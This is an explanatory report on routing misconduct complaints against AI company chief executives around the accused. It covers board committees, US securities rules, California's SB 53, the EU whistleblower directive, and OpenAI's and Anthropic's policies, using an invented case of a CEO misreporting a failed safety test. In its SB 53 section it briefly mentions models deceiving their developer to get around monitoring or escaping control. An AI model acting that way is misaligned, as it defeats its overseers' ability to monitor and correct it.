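# Independent investigation of complaints against senior executives at AI companies

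## Complaints that accuse a company's leaders

Most large companies ask employees to report wrongdoing, and they have a complaint line and investigators to handle the reports. This system works well enough when the accused person ranks below the investigators, but it works badly when a complaint names the chief executive or another senior leader, because the lawyers, personnel staff and security staff who would normally investigate all work for that person. Boards, lawyers and legislators have therefore devised ways to send such complaints to directors who are not managers, to outside investigators, or to a public authority.

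The accused executive is the leader named in a complaint. The term does not imply any finding against that person. A reporting line links an employee to the person who decides their work, pay and continued employment. A bypass route is a path for a complaint that avoids the accused executive and everyone who reports to them.

### Who does what in a company

A company's board of directors has authority over its chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs a large share of big American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Under the corporate governance principles that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, publishes as an international standard, the board also selects the chief executive and replaces them when necessary.

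Some directors are also managers, and the chief executive often sits on the board. An independent director is not a manager and has no tie to the company or its leaders that would sway the director's judgment. Family and financial ties are the obvious ones, but ties can also form over long service, and many countries stop counting directors as independent after a set number of years.

Boards do much of their work through committees. The audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the accounts and internal controls, often receives serious complaints. A board can also set up a temporary special committee, giving a few directors authority over one matter, such as an inquiry into the chief executive. Delaware law lets a board give such a committee nearly all of the board's powers over the business. The OECD says a committee needs access to information, its own funding and the freedom to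 hire outside lawyers.

The general counsel and the compliance staff rank below the board. The general counsel is the company's chief lawyer, whose client is the company, not the chief executive, though at most companies the general counsel reports to the chief executive. The compliance staff check that the company follows the law and its own rules, and they usually run the complaint line.

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an employee who sees a colleague copying confidential files can tell a manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department or the security investigators, or can write anonymously to a hotline that the compliance team manages. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. Staff check for conflicts of interest, then assign the case, typically to a compliance, employee relations or security team. The investigator collects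 documents, interviews people, works out whether anyone broke a law or a policy, and takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on an outcome. If the allegations are serious enough, the company may also notify the audit committee.

Complaints normally go up the reporting line to someone with authority over the person accused. Only the board has authority over a chief executive, and it normally learns of a complaint only if someone who works for the chief executive passes it on.

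### The failed-test case

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that breaks the law, a regulation or company policy, or that creates a health or safety risk in the workplace. Fraud, harassment and intentional violations of its AI policies all count. A misconduct complaint against an executive alleges that a particular leader did something of this kind, and it calls for a finding on whether that person did.

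In an invented case, an engineer at an AI company reports that the chief executive told the board a new model had passed a safety test when it had failed. The company's safety and security teams both report to the chief executive. The safety team holds the test results, and the security team holds the logs of internal messages, which might show what the chief executive had read before the board met.

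The directors heard the statement themselves, but they depend on records held by the chief executive's subordinates to learn whether the model failed and whether the chief executive knew. There may be an innocent explanation. For example, the chief executive may have been working from an old summary, or the model may have passed a second run that the engineer never heard about.

If the chief executive had told the board plainly that the model failed, and had recommended releasing it anyway with extra monitoring, the engineer would only be disagreeing with a safety decision. OpenAI tells its staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." The case would be borderline if managers had lowered the pass mark a week before the meeting, so that "passed" was literally true. Whether that is misconduct depends on what the chief executive told the directors about the change,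 and why. OpenAI handles safety concerns and misconduct differently. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern, and intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. A misconduct report can lead to an investigation. For a safety concern, the compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information, and OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation.

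In a review of a technical incident, engineers try to find out what broke and how to stop it from breaking again, and they usually avoid assigning blame. Such a review would be the right response if a software fault had recorded the failure as a pass and the chief executive had repeated what the dashboard showed. It would no longer be enough if the engineers found a message warning the chief executive of the fault the day before the meeting.

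Routine audits don't depend on an accusation. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal auditors who report directly to the board and follow a plan it has approved in advance to check whether the company's controls work as intended. An auditor who samples past release decisions might notice that the slides shown to the board do not match the test records. Because that finding casts suspicion on a person, the directors would do well to treat it from then on as they would a complaint, even though nobody has made one.

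In a criminal inquiry, police and prosecutors can compel evidence, but to convict anyone they must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A board can act on far less. At Nvidia, whose directors opened an inquiry into chief executive Jensen Huang in November 2026, a majority of the directors can remove any officer with or without cause, according to Mint's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces board scrutiny*. If the chief executive in the failed-test case had given the same false assurance to investors who were about to buy shares, a prosecutor might suspect fraud. The directors would still have to decide whether to keep their chief executive, perhaps long before any trial.

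### Why the complaint should go around the executive

The argument for a bypass route is that people judge less freely when the person they are judging controls their careers. An accused executive controls the careers of the people who would otherwise investigate, so someone else must control the inquiry.

In the failed-test case, the organization chart shows that the accused controls those careers. An executive can also influence the board that is supposed to supervise them. In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014) measured the share of a company's top executives and directors who were appointed during the current chief executive's tenure. Where that share was higher, fraud was more likely to occur and less likely to be detected. To check that this link was not a coincidence, they used events that change the share for reasons unrelated to fraud, such as the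 deaths of executives and directors, and the link held. Ties from a shared school or former employer had mostly insignificant effects on detection, which suggests that the power to appoint people matters more than having known them before. Of the standard safeguards they examined, only an independent audit committee helped to offset the effect. The study covers directors and top executives, but not compliance or security staff in lower positions.

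The best evidence that dependence distorts judgment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For half the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had a separate agency recheck a sample of the readings. In the second year they also tied these auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and auditors under the new one were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the difference did not come from a few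 dishonest people.

Duflo and her co-authors changed several things at once, so they could not separate the effect of independence from that of the rechecks or the pay. Measuring effluent is also simpler than deciding whether one's boss lied. On the other hand, an audit team could serve up to 15 plants a year, so losing one would matter less to the team than losing an only employer would to an employee.

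The conclusion concerns control of the investigation, which means picking the investigator, setting the scope, deciding which records to collect and receiving the findings. Employees can still contribute, and somebody from the safety team will have to explain the test. But that person is then a witness, and one guide for boards on the legal site Mondaq recommends that the people first told of the complaint include no potential witnesses and nobody with a conflict of interest. Professional advice on who should lead is fairly uniform. The accounting firm PwC (2025) recommends that the audit committee or a special committee take charge when upper management is under suspicion. Tapestry Networks' *The audit committee's role in special investigations* (2024), which records discussions among audit committee members, includes advice to keep the general counsel out whenever the conduct of the executive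 they report to may be at issue.

The food company Nestlé offers a real example, though an ambiguous one. In May 2025 an employee used an internal channel to allege that the chief executive was having a relationship with a member of staff. The chief executive denied it, and the company's inquiry found no evidence. A second inquiry, led by an outside law firm, ended in the chief executive's dismissal that September, as Goswami (2025) reported in *Nestlé's CFO acknowledges board waited to launch deeper CEO probe*. The law firm's independence may not explain the different result, because further complaints with somewhat different information had arrived in the meantime, according to the finance chief's fuller account in Food Processing's *Multiple Complaints and Multiple Investigations Led to Nestle CEO Firing*. The board had also overseen the first inquiry, so if the first inquiry failed because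 it lacked independence, board oversight did not fix that while insiders were still gathering the facts.

### Two objections

Lawyers and auditors answer to codes of conduct, and many would probably resign rather than bury a complaint, but professional duty is not a sufficient safeguard. A 2023 survey by the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales, reported in the Law Gazette, found that in-house lawyers were generally well placed to resist pressure on their advice. Still, 5% had come under pressure to suppress information in conflict with their professional obligations, and few of the rest are likely to have had to investigate their own chief executive. The Gujarat auditors also had professional duties. They needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

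A general counsel's duty is to the company, so one who takes that duty seriously will bring an accusation against the chief executive to the board. This route bypasses the chief executive, but it depends on one person's courage. Even if the investigator has perfect integrity, an innocent chief executive still needs a finding that people will believe. If the head of safety in the failed-test case clears the chief executive, nobody outside the company can tell whether the finding was honest or made out of fear.

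The other objection is that a complaint channel that bypasses managers will fill up with grudges and trivia. Some data support this. NAVEX (2025), which sells complaint-line software, found that investigators at public companies substantiated between 42% and 47% of reports, depending on the region. An unsubstantiated report is not necessarily false or malicious. At Standard Chartered, a British bank, someone sent anonymous emails about the head of the investment bank to the chair, female board members, two regulators and some journalists. Choudhury, Suvarna and Wilson (2026) reported in *Standard Chartered probed investment banking chief after complaints* that the bank investigated and found no evidence for the claims.

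This is a good reason to keep the route narrow. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark* (2026) found that the median organization received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, or about 80 a year for a company of 5,000 people. Part-time directors cannot investigate all of those and don't need to, because the ordinary process can handle any complaint that does not name the people at the top of it. For the few that do, directors can make preliminary checks before opening an investigation. *Ten Key Factors for Boards To Consider When Weighing an Internal Investigation* (2023), from the law firm Skadden, tells them to ask whether similar complaints have come in before and whether regulators or the external auditors already know.

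In June 2026 the board of South Africa's Public Investment Corporation, the largest asset manager in Africa, received a 26-page complaint against its chief executive. The complainants addressed it to the chair, the deputy chair, the head of a board committee and the whistleblower office. The board began by assessing whether the allegations were credible and gave the chief executive a chance to respond, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Explosive whistleblower report nails PIC CEO* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and the corporation has said that the chief executive acted within his powers. The bypass route ensures that directors, rather than the accused executive's own staff, decide whether such a complaint has merit.

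### What is different about AI companies

These problems also occur in other industries, but several features of the AI industry make them more pressing. Founders still run many of the leading companies, and at some they also hold enough votes to choose the directors. Schuett (2024), as summarized by Gomez and colleagues, lists the difficulty of keeping auditors truly independent in fast-moving, founder-led firms among the tensions that internal audit could face there. The people best placed to judge such a leader tend to be close subordinates. Fortune (2025) reported that in 2023, for example, senior executives at OpenAI questioned Sam Altman's suitability as chief executive.

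AI companies are also secretive about their unreleased models and often about how they govern themselves. Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets and security, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may also hesitate to reveal governance practices that would expose inadequate internal processes. In January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry.

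If a chief executive misstates revenue, an outside auditor who examines the accounts every year has a fair chance of catching it. No comparable check exists for safety promises or the results of safety tests. Outside groups do test particular models for particular dangers, but at the end of 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether companies followed their own safety frameworks. One proposal is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, with a right to take serious findings to an independent body or a government. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) concedes that such a right may be hard to establish while the arrangement is voluntary.

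So the engineer in the failed-test case may be the only person both able and willing to tell the directors that what they heard was wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whistleblowers as an important source of accountability in AI development and names two possible recipients for such a disclosure, the company's board or a designated government body.

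## What the law says about keeping accused leaders out of the process

Boards are usually free to take a complaint away from the accused executive's staff, but the law seldom requires them to. The four sets of rules that matter most for AI companies are two American ones for publicly traded companies, a California law for AI developers, and a European Union directive on whistleblowing. Each provides some way for a complaint to bypass the chief executive, but none requires the company to use an outside investigator.

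| Rule | Who must comply | Complaints it covers | Who receives them | Is the accused executive kept out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 301 and Rule 10A-3 | Companies listed on US exchanges | Accounting, internal accounting controls, auditing | Depends on the audit committee's procedures | Executives cannot normally sit on the committee, but their staff may handle complaints |
| Part 205 | Lawyers who do securities work for listed companies and companies about to list | Serious breaches of securities law, fiduciary duty or similar law | The chief legal officer, then directors who are not employees | Only if the lawyer thinks that telling the executives would be futile |
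| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act | An anonymous internal channel, or the Attorney General | The company need not send that person the quarterly report |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employers with 50 or more workers | Breaches of EU law in many fields, including AI since August 2026 | An impartial person or department, or a public authority | Only through the impartiality requirement |

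### Accounting complaints at listed companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 and the federal regulation that implements it, Rule 10A-3 (eCFR, *Listing standards relating to audit committees*), require a company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The procedures must let employees raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list a company that does not comply.

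The committee's members must be directors who take no pay from the company except for their board work, which rules out the chief executive. A consulting fee to a member's spouse counts as pay to the member. The committee can hire its own lawyers, and the company must provide the funding the committee considers appropriate. When the SEC, the federal securities regulator, adopted the rule in 2003, it reasoned that advisers who depend on management for their fees may be less willing to challenge management. The rule has no exemption for founder-controlled companies, which matters because the AI industry has several of them.

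However, the SEC left each committee to design its own procedures, because it doubted that one model would suit both tiny companies and multinationals. A committee may let compliance staff open complaints and pass on only the ones they think important, even though those staff work for the chief executive. If the directors want complaints about executives to bypass those staff, they have to write that into the procedures, for example by having the hotline operator send any report that names an officer straight to the committee's chair.

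The rule also covers few of the complaints an AI company's safety staff are likely to make. The failed-test case is not an accounting matter, though it might become one if the company had booked revenue from a contract that depended on the test result.

Rule 10A-3 places no duty on a private AI company. Once the company lists its shares, it needs the complaint procedures, but its committee doesn't have to be fully independent for a year. One independent member is enough at first, and a majority must be independent within 90 days. An employee who complains in the first weeks after a listing might be writing to a committee on which most members still have ties to the company.

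### Lawyers who must report to the board

Part 205 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires individual lawyers who do securities work for a company, such as advising on its SEC filings, to report internally any credible evidence of a serious violation. The rule covers both employees and outside lawyers. It applies to violations of securities law, fiduciary duty (the loyalty and care that officers and directors owe the company) or similar laws. A chief executive who knowingly misled the directors about a safety test may well have breached that duty, so a securities lawyer who saw the proof would probably have to report it.

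The lawyer first reports to the chief legal officer, or to the chief legal officer and the chief executive together. The chief legal officer must then look into the matter. If the lawyer gets no appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee. If there is none, the report goes to another committee made up only of directors who are not employees, or to the full board if no such committee exists. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the two executives would be futile may go straight to the directors, but doesn't have to.

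A company can also set up a standing committee to handle these reports, which Part 205 calls a qualified legal compliance committee. It needs at least one member of the audit committee and two or more other directors who are not employees. The committee decides whether to investigate, and it can notify the SEC if the company fails to follow its recommendations. But it may let the chief legal officer run the investigation, and it must tell the chief executive the results when the investigation ends, even if the chief executive was the person investigated.

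Part 205 applies earlier in a company's life than Rule 10A-3. It applies once the company has filed a registration statement, the document that normally precedes a public sale of shares in the United States, even if the statement has not yet become effective. It also covers lawyers who work for a listed company's subsidiary on the parent's behalf, including at an AI laboratory inside a large listed group. It generally does not apply to a private company that has never registered any securities.

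### California's law for AI developers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was written for AI safety, so it comes much closer to the failed-test case. It took effect in January 2026 and covers two tiers of developers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. No frontier developer may retaliate against certain employees who report dangers, but only large ones must run an anonymous complaint channel. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

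*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, lists OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer in January 2026, and xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one. There are very probably more large frontier developers now, because the computing threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing. The Assembly committee cited a projection that some models in 2026 would take about 100 times as much computing power to train as in 2023. Google, Meta and Anthropic each had revenue far above $500 million in 2025, so each qualifies as a large frontier developer once it starts training a model above the threshold. A smaller developer can qualify by joining a richer corporate group. Developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot always tell who has passed the threshold.

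The channel is for covered employees, whom the act defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) if someone is harmed as a result, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A court may have to decide how many employees the definition covers. LawAI thinks it could cover only a few members of the safety team or a large share of a company's staff, including everyone who works on information security.

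The engineer in the failed-test case is probably covered, and the security employee who finds the chief executive's messages may be. An outside tester on contract is not covered, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this leaves out consultants and external auditors who may know a lot. Employees outside the definition can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation of law to the government or a superior.

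The complaint must also concern either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act itself. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain causes count, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. The act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a complaint can concern a breach of either rule.

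A lie told only to the board might not qualify. The ban applies to statements by the developer, and a court might decide that a chief executive who misleads the directors has deceived the developer rather than spoken for it. The engineer would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the claim in its public report on the model, or had released the model in breach of its framework. The act would not cover a complaint that the same chief executive had harassed someone.

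### The exception for an accused officer or director

After a covered employee makes an anonymous disclosure, the company must send that person monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This quarterly requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

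This exception means the company does not have to give a chief executive a report about their own conduct, but it does little else. Read literally, it removes the duty to share the report without forbidding the company to share it, though a court might well infer a ban from the exception's purpose. The accused executive's direct subordinates still receive the report if they are officers. The exception also depends on what the employee wrote. If the engineer reports only that "the board was told the model passed," without saying who told the board, the company could argue that nobody is accused and send the report to everyone.

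The act requires a "reasonable internal process" but does not specify who investigates, so a company could give the case to a general counsel who works for the accused. LawAI warns that employees may stay silent if the legal department, or an executive who might be the subject of a complaint, runs the reporting channel. An employee could argue in court that such a process isn't reasonable, but would find little support in the text of the act. In OpenAI's published policy, AIWI found no separate procedure for complaints against senior leaders, though the company may have one in practice.

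The independent directors do get the quarterly report. This may be the act's most useful contribution, because it means the chief executive's staff cannot lawfully keep a complaint from the board forever. But they can keep it for almost three months, long enough for a model to be released or for messages to disappear. A company that took the problem seriously would send such a complaint to the independent directors the day it arrived.

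Anonymity also offers limited protection, because only a handful of people may have known about the failed test, and LawAI points out that the act does not explicitly bar a company from trying to work out who complained. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause to believe the allegation. An employee with an honest but thinly supported suspicion could therefore have no claim under the act if the company found out and fired them.

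A covered employee with reasonable cause who suffers retaliation can start a case fairly easily under the act. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

The employee can also bypass the company and report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The Attorney General runs a whistleblower hotline and must refer calls to the appropriate agency. LawAI criticizes these outside routes for not guaranteeing confidentiality, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an existing law that requires officials to keep a hotline caller's identity confidential during their initial review. It is less clear whether the caller's identity stays confidential after that.

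Inside the company, the act protects a covered employee who reports to a person with authority over them, or to another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not explicitly list the board. A director probably counts as someone with authority over an engineer, since the board is in charge of the whole company, but an engineer who writes privately to one independent director is relying on that interpretation for protection.

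### The European requirement of impartiality

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 addresses the question that SB 53 leaves open by requiring employers with 50 or more workers to designate an impartial person or department to follow up on reports. The employer must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, and the person reporting may go straight to a public authority instead. Since August 2026 these protections have also applied to people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. AIWI says that OpenAI is subject to the directive.

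However, the directive does not require the impartial person to come from outside the organization. Its preamble suggests that in smaller organizations, a compliance, legal or personnel officer who reports to the head of the organization could do the job. The directive has no special rule for a complaint that names the head, but a whistleblower could argue that the company must then choose someone else because the usual person is no longer impartial. Whether that argument succeeds would depend on how the member state has written the directive into its own law.

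The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, shareholders, board members and, as LawAI notes, the reporter's family. But it covers only reports about breaches of EU law. If the chief executive in the failed-test case misled only the directors, that would probably be a matter for national company law. If the company gave the same false result to the EU's AI regulators, the engineer would have a much better claim to protection.

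### Why it matters whom the employee tells

American securities law gives less protection to an employee who reports only to the company than to one who also reports to the government. Digital Realty Trust, a property company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers about possible violations of securities law. According to MTSU's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, he had not contacted the SEC, and he did not use the Sarbanes-Oxley procedure, which would have required an administrative complaint within 180 days. He sued instead under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which lets whistleblowers go directly to federal court, gives them longer to sue and allows them to recover double back pay.

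In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Somers because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Somers had not done so. *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (Vanatko, 2018) explains that Sarbanes-Oxley still protects people who report internally. Dodd-Frank also protects someone who reports to both the company and the SEC, even if the company retaliates only over the internal report. About 80% of the people who received SEC whistleblower awards in 2016 had gone to their employer first.

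The ruling matters to AI company employees only when the complaint involves securities law. If the chief executive in the failed-test case had also told investors that the model passed, the engineer would be safer reporting to the SEC as well as to the board. If the chief executive lied only to the board, the SEC would probably have no violation to investigate. SB 53 does not have this gap, since it can protect a covered employee who reports only to the right people inside the company.

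The advocacy group AIWI warns AI company staff that raising a concern internally may increase their risk. It adds that more than 90% of the retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower statutes involve people who reported internally. The figure comes from *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Petit and colleagues, who collected 102 decisions in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank retaliation cases from 2010 to 2018 in which the record showed whom the employee had told. In 91% the employee had reported only internally, in 5% only to the government, and in 4% to both. Tribunals found illegal retaliation in 19 of the cases, 18 of which involved only internal reports. Kohn is a whistleblower lawyer, and the paper argues for extending Dodd-Frank's protections to employees who report internally.

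The paper concludes that internal reporters face higher rates of retaliation, but its data cannot establish a rate. That would require knowing how many people reported internally and externally without suffering retaliation. Internal reporters could make up most of the retaliation cases simply because most people report internally.

A 2011 survey of American employees, used in the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), gives a rough idea of the missing number. According to Davis Polk's *Survey Shows Employees Use Internal Channels for Reporting Misconduct*, one in six had ever reported misconduct to an outside body, and only 2% had gone outside without ever telling their employer. If those shares hold for everyone who reports, about 83% report only internally, 15% do both and 2% report only outside. So even if every route were equally likely to lead to retaliation,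 about 83% of retaliation cases would involve purely internal reports.

The actual figure of 91% is not much higher. People who reported only to the government make up 5% of the cases, more than twice their share of reporters, although that is only about five people. People who reported both ways seem to do best, making up 4% of the cases against an expected 15%. This comparison is weak evidence because the survey covered every sort of misconduct, while the court cases concerned securities and related laws and left out people who settled or never sued. But it shows that the 90% figure is compatible with internal reporting being no riskier than reporting outside the company.

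Retaliation against internal reporters is still a problem. *Whistleblower Protection* (Harned, 2014) presents a 2013 survey in which 40% gave retaliation after their first internal report as a reason for reporting externally. External reporting may also be safer because, as Kohn and colleagues mention, the SEC accepts anonymous tips, and an employer can't easily punish someone it cannot identify. None of these figures separates complaints against a chief executive from complaints against a colleague, and reporting internally is presumably riskier when the accused can fire the complainant.

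## Complaints against the chief executive under OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

Because the law leaves most of the design of complaint procedures to companies, an employee who wants to accuse a chief executive depends heavily on the company's policy. OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy in full, and Anthropic has published the part that deals with its safety commitments. Neither company's published rules provide a separate route for complaints against the chief executive. Anthropic has a separate route for complaints against one of its senior safety officials, and it could extend that rule to the chief executive fairly easily.

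### The complaint's path through OpenAI

Suppose the engineer in the failed-test case works at OpenAI and wants to report that the chief executive gave the board a false test result. OpenAI's policy, adopted on January 12, 2026, invites staff to report misconduct in whatever way they find most comfortable. Its suggested channels range from the employee's manager to an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line, and some offices abroad also have a grievance committee. The list includes no board members, and the people on it presumably all work for the chief executive, directly or indirectly.

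The list gives only examples, so an engineer who wrote to a director would not be breaking the policy. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed several of them, and its *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reproduces their answers. OpenAI answered that staff could report to a board member or a board committee. But neither the policy then in force nor the current one mentions this option, so the engineer would have to hear about it from someone else.

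Under OpenAI's policy, staff confirm that there are no conflicts of interest before assigning a case. This works well for complaints against middle managers. If a complaint names the head of Employee Relations, for example, Compliance can take it. If it names the chief executive, every team has the same conflict, so the check, read strictly, would disqualify them all, and the policy has no instructions for that situation. A good compliance officer would call the audit committee, but OpenAI does not define "conflict", so a more timid officer could decide that it means something personal, like a friendship with the accused, and proceed.

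An investigation team takes the case only if the allegation is credible, so somebody has to judge whether it is. When the allegation is against the chief executive, that person is probably one of the chief executive's subordinates. The chief executive can also fire the security teams, which might otherwise be the natural choice in the failed-test case because they hold the message logs.

OpenAI may notify the audit committee of a complaint, depending on how serious the allegations are. Most compliance officers would probably report to the committee an allegation as serious as the chief executive lying to the board about safety, but the policy leaves the decision to them and sets no deadline. The policy also doesn't give the committee control of the investigation, though directors who knew about the complaint could take over the investigation.

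The earlier policy was arguably better on this point. In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) told staff that it had a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns" directly to the audit committee. It did not publish the categories, but fixed categories are safer than judging seriousness case by case, because no employee has to decide whether to send a complaint about the boss to the board. OpenAI may well still use this process internally, but when it announced the new policy, it wrote only that it may share certain issues with the committee (OpenAI, 2026).

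After the investigator reaches a conclusion, the policy calls for them to discuss it with HR and others who need to know, then report to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. A chief executive has no manager. The sensible interpretation is that the board takes the manager's place, but the chief executive's subordinates would still discuss the findings before the directors saw them. The policy could also be read, less sensibly, as letting the general counsel or the head of Compliance settle the matter without the board.

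The engineer should hear back within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances. For some kinds of complaint, such as harassment and discrimination, OpenAI may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case. OpenAI does not list false statements to the board among these kinds. AIWI found no way in the policy to appeal an outcome.

An engineer who suspects a cover-up can still go to a public authority. OpenAI's policy protects good-faith reports to outside authorities and does not require the employee to tell the company first. It gives the California Attorney General's hotline as an example and states that the hotline takes reports of violations of fiduciary responsibility, which could include a chief executive's lie to the directors. The policy therefore explains more clearly how to take such a complaint to the state than how to take it to the board.

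### Misconduct or a safety concern

So far the complaint has followed the misconduct process. OpenAI could also treat the same facts as an AI safety concern, and the process for those concerns does not involve a formal investigation. Compliance probably decides which process to use, since it runs the Integrity Line and tracks each concern.

The choice is awkward because OpenAI lists a breach of its own AI safety policies as misconduct only if the breach was intentional. Staff must classify the report at the start, before any investigation has tried to establish whether the chief executive acted intentionally. They have to guess, and if they give their boss the benefit of the doubt, there may be no investigation.

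On the safety route, Compliance and the technical experts can conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that the right people have made or are making. Otherwise they can take it to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. In the failed-test case, the experts would probably come from the safety team, and "senior leadership" includes the chief executive, so the complaint could reach the accused executive without anyone breaking a rule.

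The safety route could still help here, since the directors in the failed-test case lacked the information they needed. It might also work faster than an investigation. If the concern reached the Safety and Security Committee, the directors could delay the release while they found out how dangerous the model was. But once they had the correct test result, the process would have achieved its aim without anyone asking whether the chief executive had lied.

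It would be better for the engineer to allege separately that the model failed the test and that the chief executive knew this and told the board otherwise. OpenAI does not explain whether one report can follow both routes. A report that mentions only the failed test is more likely to be handled only through the safety route.

The 2024 policy handled safety complaints worse than the 2026 policy does. It separated misconduct from disagreements about business or policy decisions, including product launches, which it referred to the teams responsible for the subject. A complaint about releasing a model that had failed its test might have gone to the people who released it. The legal department also had a larger role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that the lawyers who received complaints would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The 2026 policy gives Compliance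 the central role.

OpenAI's 2024 policy banned staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 revision doesn't repeat the ban, although it states that OpenAI has no access to metadata that could identify the sender.

### How much the published text proves

AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on its 2024 policy. In a preliminary review in January 2026, AIWI found that the new version fully or partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations. AIWI praised the stronger role for Compliance, the separate category for safety concerns and the new deadlines, and called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published.

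OpenAI's policy still has gaps that matter a great deal for a complaint against the chief executive. AIWI found no stated separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and could not tell how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. For employees in the European Union, the policy's appendix designates Compliance as the impartial function that EU law requires, but it offers no substitute when Compliance would have to investigate its own boss. The lack of a separate route is a weakness in the policy, but probably not a breach of SB 53. AIWI counts such a route among the act's requirements, which seems to go too far, since the act only lets the company leave an accused officer or director out of the quarterly report.

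OpenAI could fairly reply that it wrote the policy as a guide for employees and that its investigators may follow stricter, unpublished rules. AIWI accepts that this is possible. The Future of Life Institute's survey gives the reply some support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all answered that their whistleblowing staff can investigate senior management on their own initiative and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI also listed the board or its audit committee among those responsible for overseeing the system.

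These answers are some evidence, but the companies were describing themselves, and each picked the most flattering of three options. Permission to investigate the chief executive also doesn't protect the investigator's job afterwards. xAI claimed the same independence as the others, but it named its compliance or legal department as the overseer and did not list the board as a place where staff could report.

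Unpublished rules, even good ones, are also a problem because the engineer has to decide whether to report before seeing how the company handles the complaint. If the published policy seems to send the complaint to the chief executive's subordinates, the engineer may not report it and so never learn that the real procedure is better.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its policy on noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the noncompliance policy covers only suspected breaches of those rules. Anthropic handles other misconduct under separate policies, which it had not published at the time.

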